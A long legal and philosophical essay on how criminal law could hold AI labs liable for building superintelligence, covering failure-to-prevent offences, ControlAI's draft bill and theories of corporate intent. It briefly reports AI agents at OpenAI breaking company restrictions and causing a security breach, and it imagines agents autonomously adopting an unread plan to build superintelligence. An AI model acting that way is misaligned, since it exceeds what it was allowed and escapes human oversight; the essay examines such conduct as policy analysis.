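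The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) has charged United Insurance Brokers with failure to prevent bribery. Intermediaries in the United States allegedly bribed officials in Ecuador between 2013 and 2016 for reinsurance contracts worth $38 million. If the company contests the charge, this will be the first SFO case of its kind to go before a jury, according to the SFO's *UK insurance broker charged with failure to prevent bribery*. (The Crown Prosecution Service brought the earlier jury case, against Skansen.) A judge has set the trial for June 2027, according to *United Insurance Brokers faces June 2027 trial over Ecuadorian bribery claims* (Coyle, 2025).

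The tax offences came into force in September 2017, and HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, took almost eight years to bring its first prosecution. Simmons & Simmons' *First prosecution for failure to prevent facilitation of tax evasion* (2025) names the defendant as Bennett Verby, an accountancy firm in Stockport. HMRC alleges a fraud involving repayments for research and development, and has also charged six individuals, including a former director. The trial is listed for September 2027. By the end of 2025, HMRC had 11 live investigations and 32 possible cases under review, and had rejected another 126, according to ICAEW's *Tax news in brief* (2026). By July 2026 it had 13 investigations, according to White's *HMRC Investigating 13 Cos. For Failure To Prevent Tax Fraud* (2026).

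Kennedys' *The first prosecution of the corporate offence* says some people had called the tax offence a "paper tiger". A shortage of prosecutions could also mean that companies improved their procedures and prevented the crimes, but HMRC's figures can't distinguish between these explanations. The fraud offence is too new to judge. Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) found no publicised case when the offence was a year old, and considered this unsurprising because large fraud investigations take years.

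### A hypothetical offence of failing to prevent superintelligence

The government could not simply add superintelligence to the existing fraud offence. Ministers can extend the list of base offences by regulation, but only to crimes of dishonesty, crimes similar to those already listed, and certain money-laundering offences. A researcher who trained a superintelligence quite openly would not have been dishonest. Parliament would have to create a new offence, perhaps in these terms:

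"A developer is guilty of an offence if a person associated with it commits a superintelligence offence while acting in that capacity. It is a defence for the developer to prove that it had such prevention procedures as it was reasonable in all the circumstances to expect."

The statute could define a developer as an organisation that controls more than a set amount of computing power, including rented chips. This would cover a start-up with 40 researchers but not an ordinary business such as a garden centre.

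Associated persons would include employees, contractors, subsidiaries and anyone else performing services for the developer. If a lab paid another firm to run its training jobs, that firm would be associated with the lab. A customer who rented chips from a cloud company would not normally be associated with it, because the cloud company is performing the service for the customer. Parliament would need to impose a separate duty if it wanted cloud companies to supervise their customers.

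The base offence could be the main prohibition in ControlAI's draft bill, which covers intentional and reckless development. The tax offences are a better model than the bribery or fraud offences for linking the base offence to the organisation, because they do not require an intent to benefit it. The lab would therefore be liable even if a researcher pursued superintelligence to benefit humanity rather than the lab. It would probably not be liable if a researcher stole its code and trained a model at home, because they would no longer be acting as its employee.

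The lab's procedures could start with controls on its computing power. Its software could block any training run above a certain size until somebody outside the research team had approved it. In its request, the team would state the run's purpose and the abilities it expected the model to gain. The lab would also need to count related runs together, so that a team could not avoid approval by dividing a large run into small ones.

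The lab could then set capability thresholds in advance, test each model during training for skills such as unaided hacking, and pause when the model reached a threshold until reviewers decided whether to continue. Independent reviewers could also compare each project's plans with the team's actual work, and check that the people approving training runs had seen the relevant forecasts and test results.

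Precautions for containing a finished superintelligence, such as a plan to lock it in a secure data centre, should not count, because they do not prevent it from being built. ControlAI have a similar rule for recklessness, under which a court must consider any extra precautions the developer took, but not those meant to manage the risks from a superintelligence rather than to prevent its development.

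### Somebody still has to be guilty

Under this offence, the lab's own aim would not matter. In the earlier example, a researcher secretly hoped that a routine training run would produce superintelligence. An American court could convict the lab however good its precautions were, and section 250 would not apply because the researcher is not a senior manager. Under the hypothetical offence, the researcher's purpose would establish the base offence, and the lab's guilt would depend on its procedures. If the manager had approved the run without looking at its design, the lab would probably be guilty. If independent reviewers had examined the design and the researcher had deceived them with false documents, the lab would have a good defence. The directors' aims would be relevant only as evidence of whether they meant the procedures to work.

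But the prosecutor would still have to prove some associate's intent or recklessness. If only the chief executive wants superintelligence and other people approve and start the run, it may be hard to find one person who committed the whole offence.

In the example of the three teams, the manager who approved the run without seeing the forecasts may have committed no offence, and probably nobody else did either. The lab would then be not guilty and would not have to defend its procedures, even though she didn't see the forecasts because those procedures were bad. If the lab had sent her the forecasts and she had still approved the run, there would have been a base offence. A lab may therefore avoid liability because it communicates badly, even though the failure-to-prevent offence is supposed to punish poor organisation.

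AI agents would create another gap. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot commit a crime. If agents running a lab's experiments began to improve a model in ways nobody had asked for, the prosecutor would have to find a human who had acted intentionally or recklessly, perhaps by giving the agents too much freedom.

The offence would also matter less when the offender is senior. Baker McKenzie warn that prosecutors may avoid the defences in failure-to-prevent offences by using section 250, which has no procedures defence. The new offence would mainly make labs liable for the acts of their junior researchers, contractors and subsidiaries.

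### A duty that needs no offender

Section 13 of ControlAI's draft would create an offence that does not depend on an associate's guilt. The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions against material improvements in the precursor skills, such as unaided hacking. A developer that failed, without a reasonable excuse, to take those precautions would commit an offence under section 13(9). The prosecutor would need to prove what the rules required and that the developer had not done it.

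The rules would have to require developers to filter out training data likely to improve a precursor skill, and to make sure that training does not reward behaviour that contributes to one. Developers would also have to identify and manage abilities that are harmless in themselves but likely to transfer. For example, skill at finding software bugs might transfer to hacking.

This offence could apply to the lab with three teams. If the rules required the lab to assess how a more efficient training method would affect the precursor skills, and it did not, it would be guilty even though no employee was. The offence could also apply to the lab whose AI agents did unexpected work, if the rules covered their training.

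The disadvantage is that the government has to know which precautions are right. Before making the rules, the Home Secretary would have to tell Parliament what threats they address, how each precaution is meant to help and what evidence supports it. The Home Secretary would then review that assessment at least every six months. AI can change a lot in that time, and a lab that followed outdated rules would not violate section 13(9). A failure-to-prevent offence leaves the lab to design its own precautions, which is useful when the lab understands its models better than the government does.

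Section 20 of the draft limits the penalty for a breach to a fine, with the maximum to be set by regulation. It also mistakenly refers to an offence under section 13(7), which sets out the Home Secretary's own duty to review the assessment. Judges can correct an obvious slip, but they are more cautious with criminal statutes, so Parliament would do better to fix it.

### Paper compliance

Critics of the procedures defence worry that companies will buy impressive documents without changing their conduct. A lab could give everyone an hour of online training, require a form for each training run and approve every form. Its lawyers would then show the jury these records as evidence for the defence.

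The lab has to persuade the jury that its procedures were reasonable, which gives some protection against paper compliance. HSF Kramer's *Ultra Electronics DPA* concludes that procedures need to suit the specific risks a company faces, and a generic file would not. Paper compliance may also be easier to expose at an AI lab than at a company that hires agents abroad, because computers can log every training run, approval and test, while a prosecutor can rarely reconstruct what an agent told an official. If the logs showed that a reviewer spent two minutes on each of 400 runs in a year and approved them all, the jury would probably conclude that the review was a formality.

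This only partly answers the objection. Nobody yet knows which procedures would reliably prevent superintelligence, so a jury might have to choose between experts who disagree. A lab could also sincerely follow expensive procedures that don't work.

The duty offence has a similar problem, because a lab could follow the rules exactly while looking for ways around their purpose. ControlAI partly deal with this by keeping the main offence alongside section 13, and the draft does not make compliance with the prescribed precautions a defence to intentional development.

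### A mild name for a grave wrong

"Failing to prevent" sounds like poor supervision. If a lab's leaders set out to build something that could overpower the state, convicting the lab of inadequate procedures would seriously understate what it did. The difference in punishment could also be large. Under ControlAI's draft, a company that commits the main offence faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court must order it to forfeit its models and other relevant materials.

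Prosecutors could still charge the main offence where they had the evidence. Many other labs' actual wrong would have been poor supervision, and a lab that carelessly let one researcher pursue superintelligence does not deserve the same label as one that told the researcher to do it.

The objection is stronger when companies can negotiate. Parliament put the bribery, tax and fraud offences on the list of crimes for which a company can obtain a deferred prosecution agreement. If it added failure to prevent superintelligence but left out the main offence, a lab would have a strong reason to offer money and cooperation in return for the milder charge. Prosecutors might well accept, since they would not have to prove anybody's purpose to a jury. Parliament could reduce this risk by leaving both offences off the list, but labs would then have less reason to report their own failures.

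### Punishment after the harm

United Insurance Brokers will go on trial more than eleven years after the last alleged bribe. The SFO opened its investigation of Ultra in 2018 and settled in 2026. Delays like these are frustrating in a bribery case, but if a superintelligence had already caused a catastrophe, a trial might be pointless or impossible, and no fine could repair the damage.

A failure-to-prevent offence could, however, apply before a superintelligence exists. ControlAI's main prohibition covers activities designed to develop one, so the base offence could occur at the start of a project. An inspector could discover a breach of the prescribed precautions even earlier. The threat of punishment might also persuade a lab to install controls before anything went wrong, though it would have little effect on people who expected superintelligence to make them rich or put them beyond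 the reach of any court.

The more direct reply is that the government needs powers to stop dangerous work without waiting for a trial. Section 26 of ControlAI's draft would let the Home Secretary order a developer to suspend an activity if the Home Secretary reasonably believed that the developer had broken the law or was likely to, and that continuing created a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. Under Section 29, the Home Secretary could order even a developer that had done nothing wrong to stop for up to six months if a model's precursor skills were approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security. The Home Secretary could renew that order. Disobeying either order could lead to two years in prison. Neither order would require the Home Secretary to decide what the company intended, but both would depend on finding out about the work in time.

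## Intent found in a company's own decisions and systems

Failure-to-prevent offences let a prosecutor convict a lab without proving that it intended to build superintelligence. Some philosophers and lawyers think a prosecutor could instead use the lab's decisions, policies and systems to prove that the lab itself intended this, even if none of its employees did. This organisational intent differs from the collective intent that American judges have doubted, which adds together what several employees were each thinking.

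### French's internal decision structures

The philosopher Peter French gave the best-known early version of the argument in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). His version has four main steps.

1. One event can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Hamlet means to kill the man behind the curtain, but he does not mean to kill Polonius, who turns out to be that man. Anyone whose behaviour is intentional under at least one description is an agent.
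2. Every company has an internal decision structure. This consists of a chart of who may decide what, together with rules for recognising when a decision is the company's own, including whether it fits company policy.
3. When people decide something by following that structure, there are two true descriptions of the same event: several people voted, and the company decided.
4. The company's policies supply reasons for the decision, and these can differ from the voters' private reasons. If the decision carries out a policy, the company made it for the company's reasons, and therefore intentionally.

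French imagined three Gulf Oil executives voting on whether to join a uranium cartel. One might vote yes hoping for a promotion. Gulf's reason for joining would still be one found in its policies, such as higher profits.

To prove that a lab aimed at superintelligence, a prosecutor following French would look for a decision that was made by whoever the lab's rules authorised and that carried out a policy of building it. Public statements might not be enough. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that "before anything else, we are a *superintelligence* research company". On French's account, this is evidence of OpenAI's intention, rather than of Altman's opinion, only if the company's rules let its chief executive set policy that way or its budgets and plans put the statement into practice.

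People in companies often ignore the official structure. If a lab's founder makes every decision in private messages and the board approves them afterwards, that structure is a poor guide to what the company is trying to do.

### Three directors

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company's intention is more than a name for what its executives agree on. They use an argument that Pettit had set out in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003). Suppose a lab's three directors vote on two statements.

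| | "We will automate AI research" | "Doing so will produce superintelligence" | "We will produce superintelligence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

B expects automation to produce only better products. C expects it to produce superintelligence and therefore opposes it. Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

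The board could let its votes on the premises decide the conclusion. The company's position would then be that it will produce superintelligence, although two of its three directors disagree. The board could instead vote directly on the conclusion and hold contradictory views, or it could go back and reject one of the premises.

Pettit argues that any group with a lasting purpose will face choices like this, because its earlier decisions will sometimes dictate what it should decide next. A political party that has promised not to raise taxes, and then promised to spend more on defence, can't simply hold a fresh vote on the rest of its budget. A group that keeps contradicting itself can't pursue its purpose effectively, and nobody will trust it. It therefore has to enforce consistency as a group, sometimes by overriding what its members think. Pettit concludes that something that forms judgments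 and intentions, keeps them reasonably consistent over time and acts on them has everything we normally require of an agent.

List and Pettit also proved that changing the voting rule cannot remove the problem if the rule must meet three conditions. It must accept any combination of consistent individual opinions, count every member equally and decide every statement by the same method. No such rule can guarantee that the group's answers to connected questions, like those in the table, will be both complete and consistent.

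In the table, A believes the conclusion, but with three premises it is possible that nobody does. The premises might be that the lab will automate research, that automation will produce AI that improves itself, and that such AI will become superintelligent. If each of the three directors rejects a different premise, each premise passes two to one, but no director thinks the lab will produce superintelligence. Pettit has a similar example, in which three worker-owners all oppose giving up a pay rise to fund safety measures, while majorities accept every consideration in favour of doing so. A prosecutor who had to find one director of the lab who foresaw superintelligence would fail.

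### From foresight to purpose

The two premises in the table establish foresight at most. The company plans to do something and believes that superintelligence will result. If "will" means "is practically certain to", the company has knowledge, but superintelligence is still not its purpose. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) draws the same distinction with a mountaineer who knows that a climb endangers his health. He endangers it intentionally in a weak sense, since he goes ahead knowingly, but he isn't trying to endanger it.

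Attributing purpose to the company would require another premise, such as "We are automating AI research in order to produce superintelligence". Even A might reject that premise, since A may see superintelligence as a regrettable side effect of a profitable plan.

But voting on premises can give a company a purpose that most of its directors reject. Suppose the statements are "We should do whatever will make the most money" and "Building superintelligence will make the most money", and the votes follow the same pattern. If the board is committed to letting the premises decide, the company adopts superintelligence as a means to profit. People act in order to bring about the means they choose, so building superintelligence would be one of the company's purposes. A goal and a belief about how to achieve it can together produce a new aim, which employees' separate aims do not. The prosecutor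 would have to show that the board was committed to deciding this way. Most boards vote on the proposal itself, and B and C would have voted against this one.

Pettit's later article also suggests a test. An agent adjusts how it pursues its goal as circumstances change, much as a robot built to set bottles upright adjusts its grip for a larger bottle. Suppose the lab's automated research kept producing excellent products but stopped making progress towards superintelligence. If the lab moved its chips and staff to another route towards superintelligence, that was probably its aim, but if it was content with the products, superintelligence was probably a side effect. A prosecutor could look for such an episode in the lab's history, though there may not have been one.

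### The individualist objection

Other philosophers deny that companies intend anything. Manuel Velasquez argued in *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983) that people are responsible for what they bring about with their own bodies by carrying out their own intentions. A company acts only through other people's bodies, so it never carries out an intention of its own with a body of its own. David Rönnegard, in *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency* (2015), adds that a company lacks the autonomy of an agent because its members determine what its procedures produce. Kirk Ludwig's *Do Corporations Have Minds of Their Own?* (2017) explains talk about what companies do in terms of people who knowingly perform certain roles. On his view, we can describe everything that happened without attributing a mind to the company.

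An individualist would say that the directors' votes, and the rule they had accepted for combining them, explain the result in the three-director example. The directors can also manipulate that result. C, worried about a prosecution, could insincerely vote against the forecast. The majority on the second premise would then disappear, and the company would officially "believe" something different, although nobody had changed their mind. *Accounting for groups*, a study of how a powerful international regulatory board reaches its judgments, gives this objection some support. It found that the board could violate each of the conditions List and Pettit use, in ways that its members' behaviour readily explained.

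Pettit replies that brain cells aren't inherently mental either. A person is an agent because of how their parts are organised, and a company can be organised in the relevant way. He accepts that a company could not exist without its members, but denies that we can infer its attitudes from theirs. As for C's insincere vote, a court can look beyond the minutes. If the lab rejected the forecast on paper but spent £200 million on a secure building for a superintelligence, it was acting on the forecast.

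Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, discusses whether group agency is real or a fiction. Lawyers may not need to settle this, since company law already contains many useful fictions. A legislature could define a company's intention by its decisions and conduct without claiming that the company has a mind. The objection would then be that a legal definition is a weaker basis for calling a company a deliberate wrongdoer than for making it pay for damage. A ban with severe penalties needs a definition that tracks something like deliberate wrongdoing.

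### Corporate culture

Australia has had such a definition since the 1990s. Under section 12.3 of its federal Criminal Code, a company has the intention, knowledge or recklessness an offence requires if it expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. A prosecutor can prove this through the board or a senior manager. A prosecutor can also prove it by showing that the company had a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance" (quoted in Bant, 2025, in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*), or that it failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance.

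The Code defines corporate culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company generally or in the part of it where the activity took place. A court may consider whether the employee who committed the offence reasonably expected a senior manager to approve it.

Suppose a lab's handbook forbade work on superintelligence, but its pretraining team paid bonuses for progress towards it, and managers laughed at colleagues who mentioned the ban. The team's culture would probably be enough to attribute intent to the lab, even if the rest of the lab were scrupulous, because the culture of the relevant part is what counts. The prosecutor would still need to prove that an employee, officer or agent had carried out the prohibited activity.

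This approach makes conviction easier partly by stretching the word "intention". A company's culture is decent evidence that it was pursuing superintelligence if the culture encouraged people to do so, but not if it merely led to an offence, perhaps because everyone was overworked. The last method of proof goes further, since it lets a court attribute intention to a company that failed to build a good culture, which most people would call negligence. Australian prosecutors have made little use of these provisions, so nobody can be confident how a jury would apply them.

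### Systems intentionality

In *Catching the corporate conscience*, the Australian law professor Elise Bant (2022) proposes a more precise account, "systems intentionality", as an alternative to the search for a directing mind. A company has no natural mind, so on her account its state of mind exists in, and is revealed by, the systems, policies and practices it actually uses.

Bant explains the model with a cake recipe. Someone who follows a recipe shows a general intention to bake and a specific intention to bake that kind of cake. The cook's intention is the one that matters, even if a food processor does the mixing. The same is true if a helper adds the eggs while daydreaming, or in the mistaken hope of ruining the cake, so long as the helper adds them correctly. The cook presumably also knows the main steps, since otherwise the cake would turn out right only by luck.

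If a cook claims to be making a cake but keeps producing pancakes, Bant would conclude that the cook intends to make pancakes unless the cook can show otherwise. A broken food processor might explain one failure, but not a year of pancakes from an unchanged recipe. By the same reasoning, the steps a company leaves out, and what it does after something goes wrong, are evidence of what it intends.

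Bant thinks that a company that uses a system always shows a general intention to do what the system does. To decide whether the company also specifically intended a result, a court looks at that system's features. A lab that runs a training programme therefore shows a general intention to train models, but a prosecutor enforcing a ban on superintelligence would still have to prove that the programme was for building it.

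The evidence would be the kind Bant lists from consumer-protection cases: internal instructions, pay and promotion criteria, audit results and the response to them, complaints, and default software settings. At a lab, the prosecutor might look at how it scored its models, whether it promoted researchers for general capability or for useful products, and what its software did when a model crossed a danger threshold. If the software continued training by default unless somebody objected, that would be some evidence of the lab's priorities.

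Inferring intent from the steps someone takes works well for pancakes because everyone knows what flour, eggs and milk produce in a frying pan. Nobody has a tested method for building superintelligence, so the same steps could serve different aims. Most of the evidence of intent would have to come from the lab's internal targets.

Bant would also require the company to explain how it was ignorant of its own system or how a supposed mistake occurred. That is reasonable in a civil case, but in a criminal trial it might conflict with the presumption of innocence, particularly in the United States after *Sandstrom*.

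### Captain Cook College

In August 2024, Australia's highest court considered Bant's work in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which offered online vocational courses. Under a federal loan programme, the government paid eligible students' fees directly to the training provider (judgment, quoted in *Unconscionability and Accountability*, 2024). Outside recruiters earned commissions for signing students up, and some enrolled people who were unsuitable or did not realise what they had agreed to.

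Bant recounts that the college originally had safeguards against this. About half the students withdrew before the fees became payable. The college then removed the safeguards, and its earnings rose sharply. The court held that the college had engaged in unconscionable conduct, which Australian consumer law prohibits.

Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems". The college had introduced the safeguards because it knew what recruiters were doing, so in her view removing them showed that it intended to profit at the students' expense. Justice Edelman reasoned similarly that the college had chosen misconduct by recruiters and unsuitable enrolments as the means of maximising profit, even if it did not desire them for their own sake.

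Edelman's distinction between means and ends would help a prosecutor in some cases. A lab that planned to build superintelligence in order to dominate the software market would intend superintelligence, even if it cared only about the market. But the distinction would also help a lab that planned to sell coding assistants and foresaw superintelligence as a by-product. The college's plan depended on enrolling students who would otherwise have withdrawn, because its extra income came from them, whereas the lab could sell its coding assistants whether or not superintelligence followed.

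The case is weaker authority on criminal purpose than it first appears, because it was a civil case and prosecuting a lab would involve a statute with a different mental element. Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* emphasises that the college lost even without evidence that its decision makers wanted to harm students. The reasoning that corporations think and act through their systems also lacked full support among the judges. Only Gordon and Edelman, two of the seven, developed it themselves, although Bant (2024), in *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, wrote that the High Court had adopted it. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, counts Justices Steward and Beech-Jones as supporting Gordon's approach, while Bant's later article says only that they arguably did.

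Two days after the judgment, in *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability*, Bant suggested that Gordon and Edelman's theories could apply across civil and criminal law, and she is probably right that they wrote in general terms. A British court could cite the theories but would not have to follow them. Cheong argues that English judges already reason about systems when they decide whether a parent company owes a duty to people its subsidiary has harmed, but those are negligence cases, which do not require proof of intention. The Law Commission considered both the corporate-culture approach and Bant's model in its review of corporate crime, and included neither among its options for reform.

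### Diamantis and the extended corporate mind

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, would give jurors a larger role. In *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016), he proposes that they infer a company's state of mind much as they infer a person's, from its behaviour and the circumstances. They would consider the company as a whole instead of looking for a guilty employee. He draws on cognitive science research on how people ordinarily attribute mental states to groups.

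Jurors could reasonably conclude that a lab was trying to build superintelligence if they heard that it had turned down profitable contracts, bought far more chips than its products required and concealed its models' most general abilities from regulators. But jurors who already distrust a company may see a plan where there was only confusion. They make similar mistakes about individuals, but an individual can at least testify about what they were thinking.

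Diamantis's *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) argues that the law should sometimes treat a company as knowing what is stored on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide. This extends to companies the view of some philosophers that a person's mind can include tools outside the brain, such as a notebook that someone with a poor memory relies on constantly. Diamantis warns that companies could otherwise escape liability by replacing employees with algorithms. On his view, a research plan written by a lab's AI system could be direct evidence of the lab's own aim.

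### When AI systems choose the research

Suppose a lab gives half its computing power to several thousand AI agents and tells them to improve its coding model. The agents propose experiments, run them and decide which to pursue. After a month, they settle on a plan to build a system that surpasses humans at every intellectual task and have it write the coding model. The lab's employees all want a better coding model, but none of them has read the plan.

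AI agents already do some of the work involved. Kolt points to Claude Code, an Anthropic AI agent that can do software engineering tasks usually done by skilled engineers, as a sign that programmers are starting to give up authority. This is good evidence that AI does much of the programming researchers used to do. It is weaker evidence about who decides what to research, and in this example the research plan matters more than the code.

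The rules that depend on a guilty employee or manager would fail here, because the only party with the aim is not a legal person. Kolt describes a simpler case, in which a founder instructs three AI agents and then leaves them to do market research, build a prototype and prepare a pitch to investors. One of them may break the law while collecting data or forecasting sales. Kolt notes that the agents' lack of legal personhood makes it difficult to hold the founder vicariously liable, even though a human who did the same might have committed a crime.

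*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, 2024) argues that the law should apply objective standards, such as reasonable care, to the people and companies that use AI, so that a program's lack of intentions does not let them escape liability. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2023) proposes treating an algorithm somewhat like an employee if the company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from its work. The Missouri Senate's *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, as introduced for the 2026 session, would hold the owner or user who directed an AI system responsible for harm it causes, and would void any attempt to shift the blame solely onto the AI. It would also prevent companies from appointing an AI system as a manager.

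The Missouri approach determines who is responsible for harm, but it doesn't establish purpose when an offence requires it. Ayres and Balkin's objective standards suit recklessness or negligence better than an offence of aiming to build superintelligence.

French's theory might provide the purpose. If the lab's rules allow the agents' choices to stand as the lab's research programme, the agents have become part of its internal decision structure, and their plan includes superintelligence as a means. Diamantis's extended mind leads to a similar result more directly. Australia's corporate culture provisions would be less useful because they require an employee, officer or agent to have carried out the offence. An AI system is not an agent in the legal sense, so the prosecutor would have to rely on whoever launched it.

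The judges in *Productivity Partners* might have disagreed about this case. Edelman referred to systems built with the authority of senior people who control the company. The lab's managers authorised the agents, but not the plan. Gordon accepted that a system may develop organically as a practice. Bant also opposes strictly requiring authority, because that would let companies plead ignorance of practices they had long tolerated.

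Bant's model is also hard to apply to AI agents. She treats automated tools as parts of a system that carry out the company's choices, and writes that "code has no autonomy in decision-making". On this view, a court can learn what the company wanted from the software's settings. That is plausible for a program that sends out invoices, but the lab in the example did not choose the agents' plan by setting a parameter, and a court that studied the agents' settings might learn only that the lab wanted better code. Bant has also applied her model to Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering supposed overpayments from welfare recipients, but there officials had chosen the faulty method of calculation, so the software was evidence of a human choice.

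It would be unfair to attribute every plan of every agent to the company. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke the company's restrictions, nobody would have said OpenAI intended it. Diamantis's control requirement would exclude such cases, but it would also favour labs that controlled their agents badly.

A better test may be what the lab did once it could have discovered the plan. French later argued, in an article on a 1979 air crash in Antarctica, that an organisation can become answerable for something it did not originally intend if it learns of the harm and fails to change its practices. If the lab's staff read the agents' plan and left the agents running, it would be reasonable to say that the lab had adopted the plan. If nobody read it for six months, the lab was probably reckless, but it would be hard to justify calling superintelligence its purpose.

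### Making automation itself the offence

ControlAI's draft UK bill avoids much of this problem by prohibiting an earlier step. Section 14 makes it an offence to "intentionally engage in activities falling within the description of an ASI precursor accelerant". An accelerant is an objective that, if achieved, would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible, and the Home Secretary would have to list automated AI research as one. The penalties are the same as for developing superintelligence, including up to life imprisonment for individuals.

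Section 6 defines automated AI research as the objective of enabling AI systems, "acting with material autonomy", to carry out AI research and development to a substantial extent. This includes choosing hypotheses, designing and training models, generating training data, changing reward mechanisms and designing specialised chips. An AI system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no human has specified or approved these before each material stage.

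The prosecutor would therefore have to prove only an intention to automate research, not an intention to build superintelligence. In the example, the agents chose the plan, but people at the lab chose to give them the research. That decision would appear in budgets and project documents, and a senior manager would probably have made it. An ordinary attribution rule would then be enough. In the three-director example, the vote to automate research could itself support a conviction, whatever the directors believed about the consequences.

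The drafting is awkward because it defines an accelerant as an objective and then makes it a crime to engage in activities that fall within that description. A court would probably read this as covering work done in pursuit of the objective. The exception for human approval is a more serious weakness. ControlAI disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when defining the precursor skills, but section 6 has no similar wording. If a research manager approved 200 of the agents' proposals a day without reading them, the lab could argue that a human had approved every stage. A judge might hold that approval means a real decision, but Parliament could remove the doubt by repeating the earlier wording.

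Section 14 could also fail to cover a lab that never decided to automate its research. One team might let agents choose its experiments, another might let them write the reward functions, and a third might stop reviewing the agents' proposals because the reviews slowed everyone down. After a year, AI systems would be directing most of the research, though no manager had set out to do this. Organisational intent would be most useful in such a case. The system is observable, unlike the route to superintelligence, and investigators could establish from the logs who or what chose each experiment. They could also find out whether the lab had removed human reviews, rewarded teams for delegating more work to agents, and left these arrangements in place after learning the result. If it had done all three, a court following Gordon's reasoning could fairly conclude that the lab intended to automate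 its research, even if no one there had proposed it.

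## When executives and researchers want different things

A lab's intention is hardest to infer from its decisions and systems when the people running it disagree about what they are trying to build. Executives, directors and researchers at the leading AI companies have disagreed in public, though not always in the ways one might expect.

### Evidence of divided aims

Some chief executives have named superintelligence as a goal. Altman has called OpenAI a superintelligence research company. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote in July 2025 that developing superintelligence was "now in sight". A month earlier, Meta had moved its AI work into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

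On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, including those of staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). By the next day more than 1,200 people had signed, some of them senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

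Some executives shared their employees' concerns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter. OpenAI responded that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, according to a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A security breach caused by OpenAI's own agents had shaken Altman and led the company to pause its model training. He later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

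Someone can want the ability to slow down and still want superintelligence, only later or more carefully. A signature on the letter would therefore be weak evidence that a researcher opposed the purpose of a training run they worked on. Altman has described superintelligence as OpenAI's business but has also suggested slowing down, so a prosecutor would have to prove what he wanted at the time of a particular run.

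The best-known dispute at the top of a lab took place in November 2023, when four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. One of the four directors, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, said within three days that he regretted his part in the decision, and he signed the letter too. Altman returned within a week, with a mostly new board.

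The directors' stated complaint was about candour, so the episode does not prove that they and Altman disagreed about superintelligence, but it shows how quickly control of a lab can change. If OpenAI had been in the middle of a month-long training run, a court trying to identify the board's purpose would have had to decide whether to consider the old board or the new one.

### An invented company

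Larkfield is an invented lab with 2,000 employees and offices in London and San Francisco. Its board has seven members and must approve any training run costing more than £100 million. A research lead with a team of 40 can start runs costing up to £10 million without anyone's approval.

Suppose both countries make it a crime to train an AI system, or direct its training, for the purpose of creating superintelligence, and neither statute has an attribution rule. Suppose also that failing to prevent this crime is an offence, and that a court is willing to consider organisational intent. The four variants below differ only in who at Larkfield wants what.

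### Variant A: the chief executive defies the board

The board has passed a resolution forbidding work on superintelligence, but the chief executive wants to build it. She tells the directors that a £150 million run is for a coding product, and they approve it. She then sets the training targets herself. The engineers who carry out her instructions also believe they are building a product.

She has committed the whole offence even though the engineers are innocent. American federal law treats anyone who wilfully causes another person to perform a criminal act as having performed it personally. English law reaches the same result by treating the engineers as her "innocent agents". The chief executive in the earlier example wanted superintelligence but had nothing to do with the run, and so did not commit the whole offence.

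Larkfield's lawyers would argue that the board's resolution put the chief executive's crime outside her authority. An agent has actual authority to do what the company has expressly or implicitly permitted, and apparent authority to do what the company's own conduct leads others reasonably to believe it has permitted. The resolution prohibited a purpose, but it left her in charge of training models. Under *Hilton*, forbidding an employee to commit a crime does not put the crime outside the scope of the job. Larkfield would be guilty under respondeat superior if she meant at least partly to benefit it, and under section 250 whether she did or not.

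The result might be different if the board had removed all her powers over training and she had started the run that night with a password nobody had cancelled. She would have no actual authority, but she would still have apparent authority if the chips belonged to a cloud company and Larkfield had left her name on the list of people who could place orders. If Larkfield had told the cloud company about the change, she would have neither kind of authority, and her conduct would be closer to burglary than to company business.

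Judges developed apparent authority mainly to protect outsiders who make contracts with a company's agents. The idea is harder to apply if the run uses Larkfield's own chips and no outsider is relying on anyone's authority. A court would then probably consider what someone in her position could ordinarily do.

Under the identification doctrine, *Barclays* would probably lead to an acquittal, because the chief executive could not approve the run alone.

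Under the failure-to-prevent offence, Larkfield would struggle to prove that its procedures were reasonable if the directors had accepted her account of the run's purpose without checking it.

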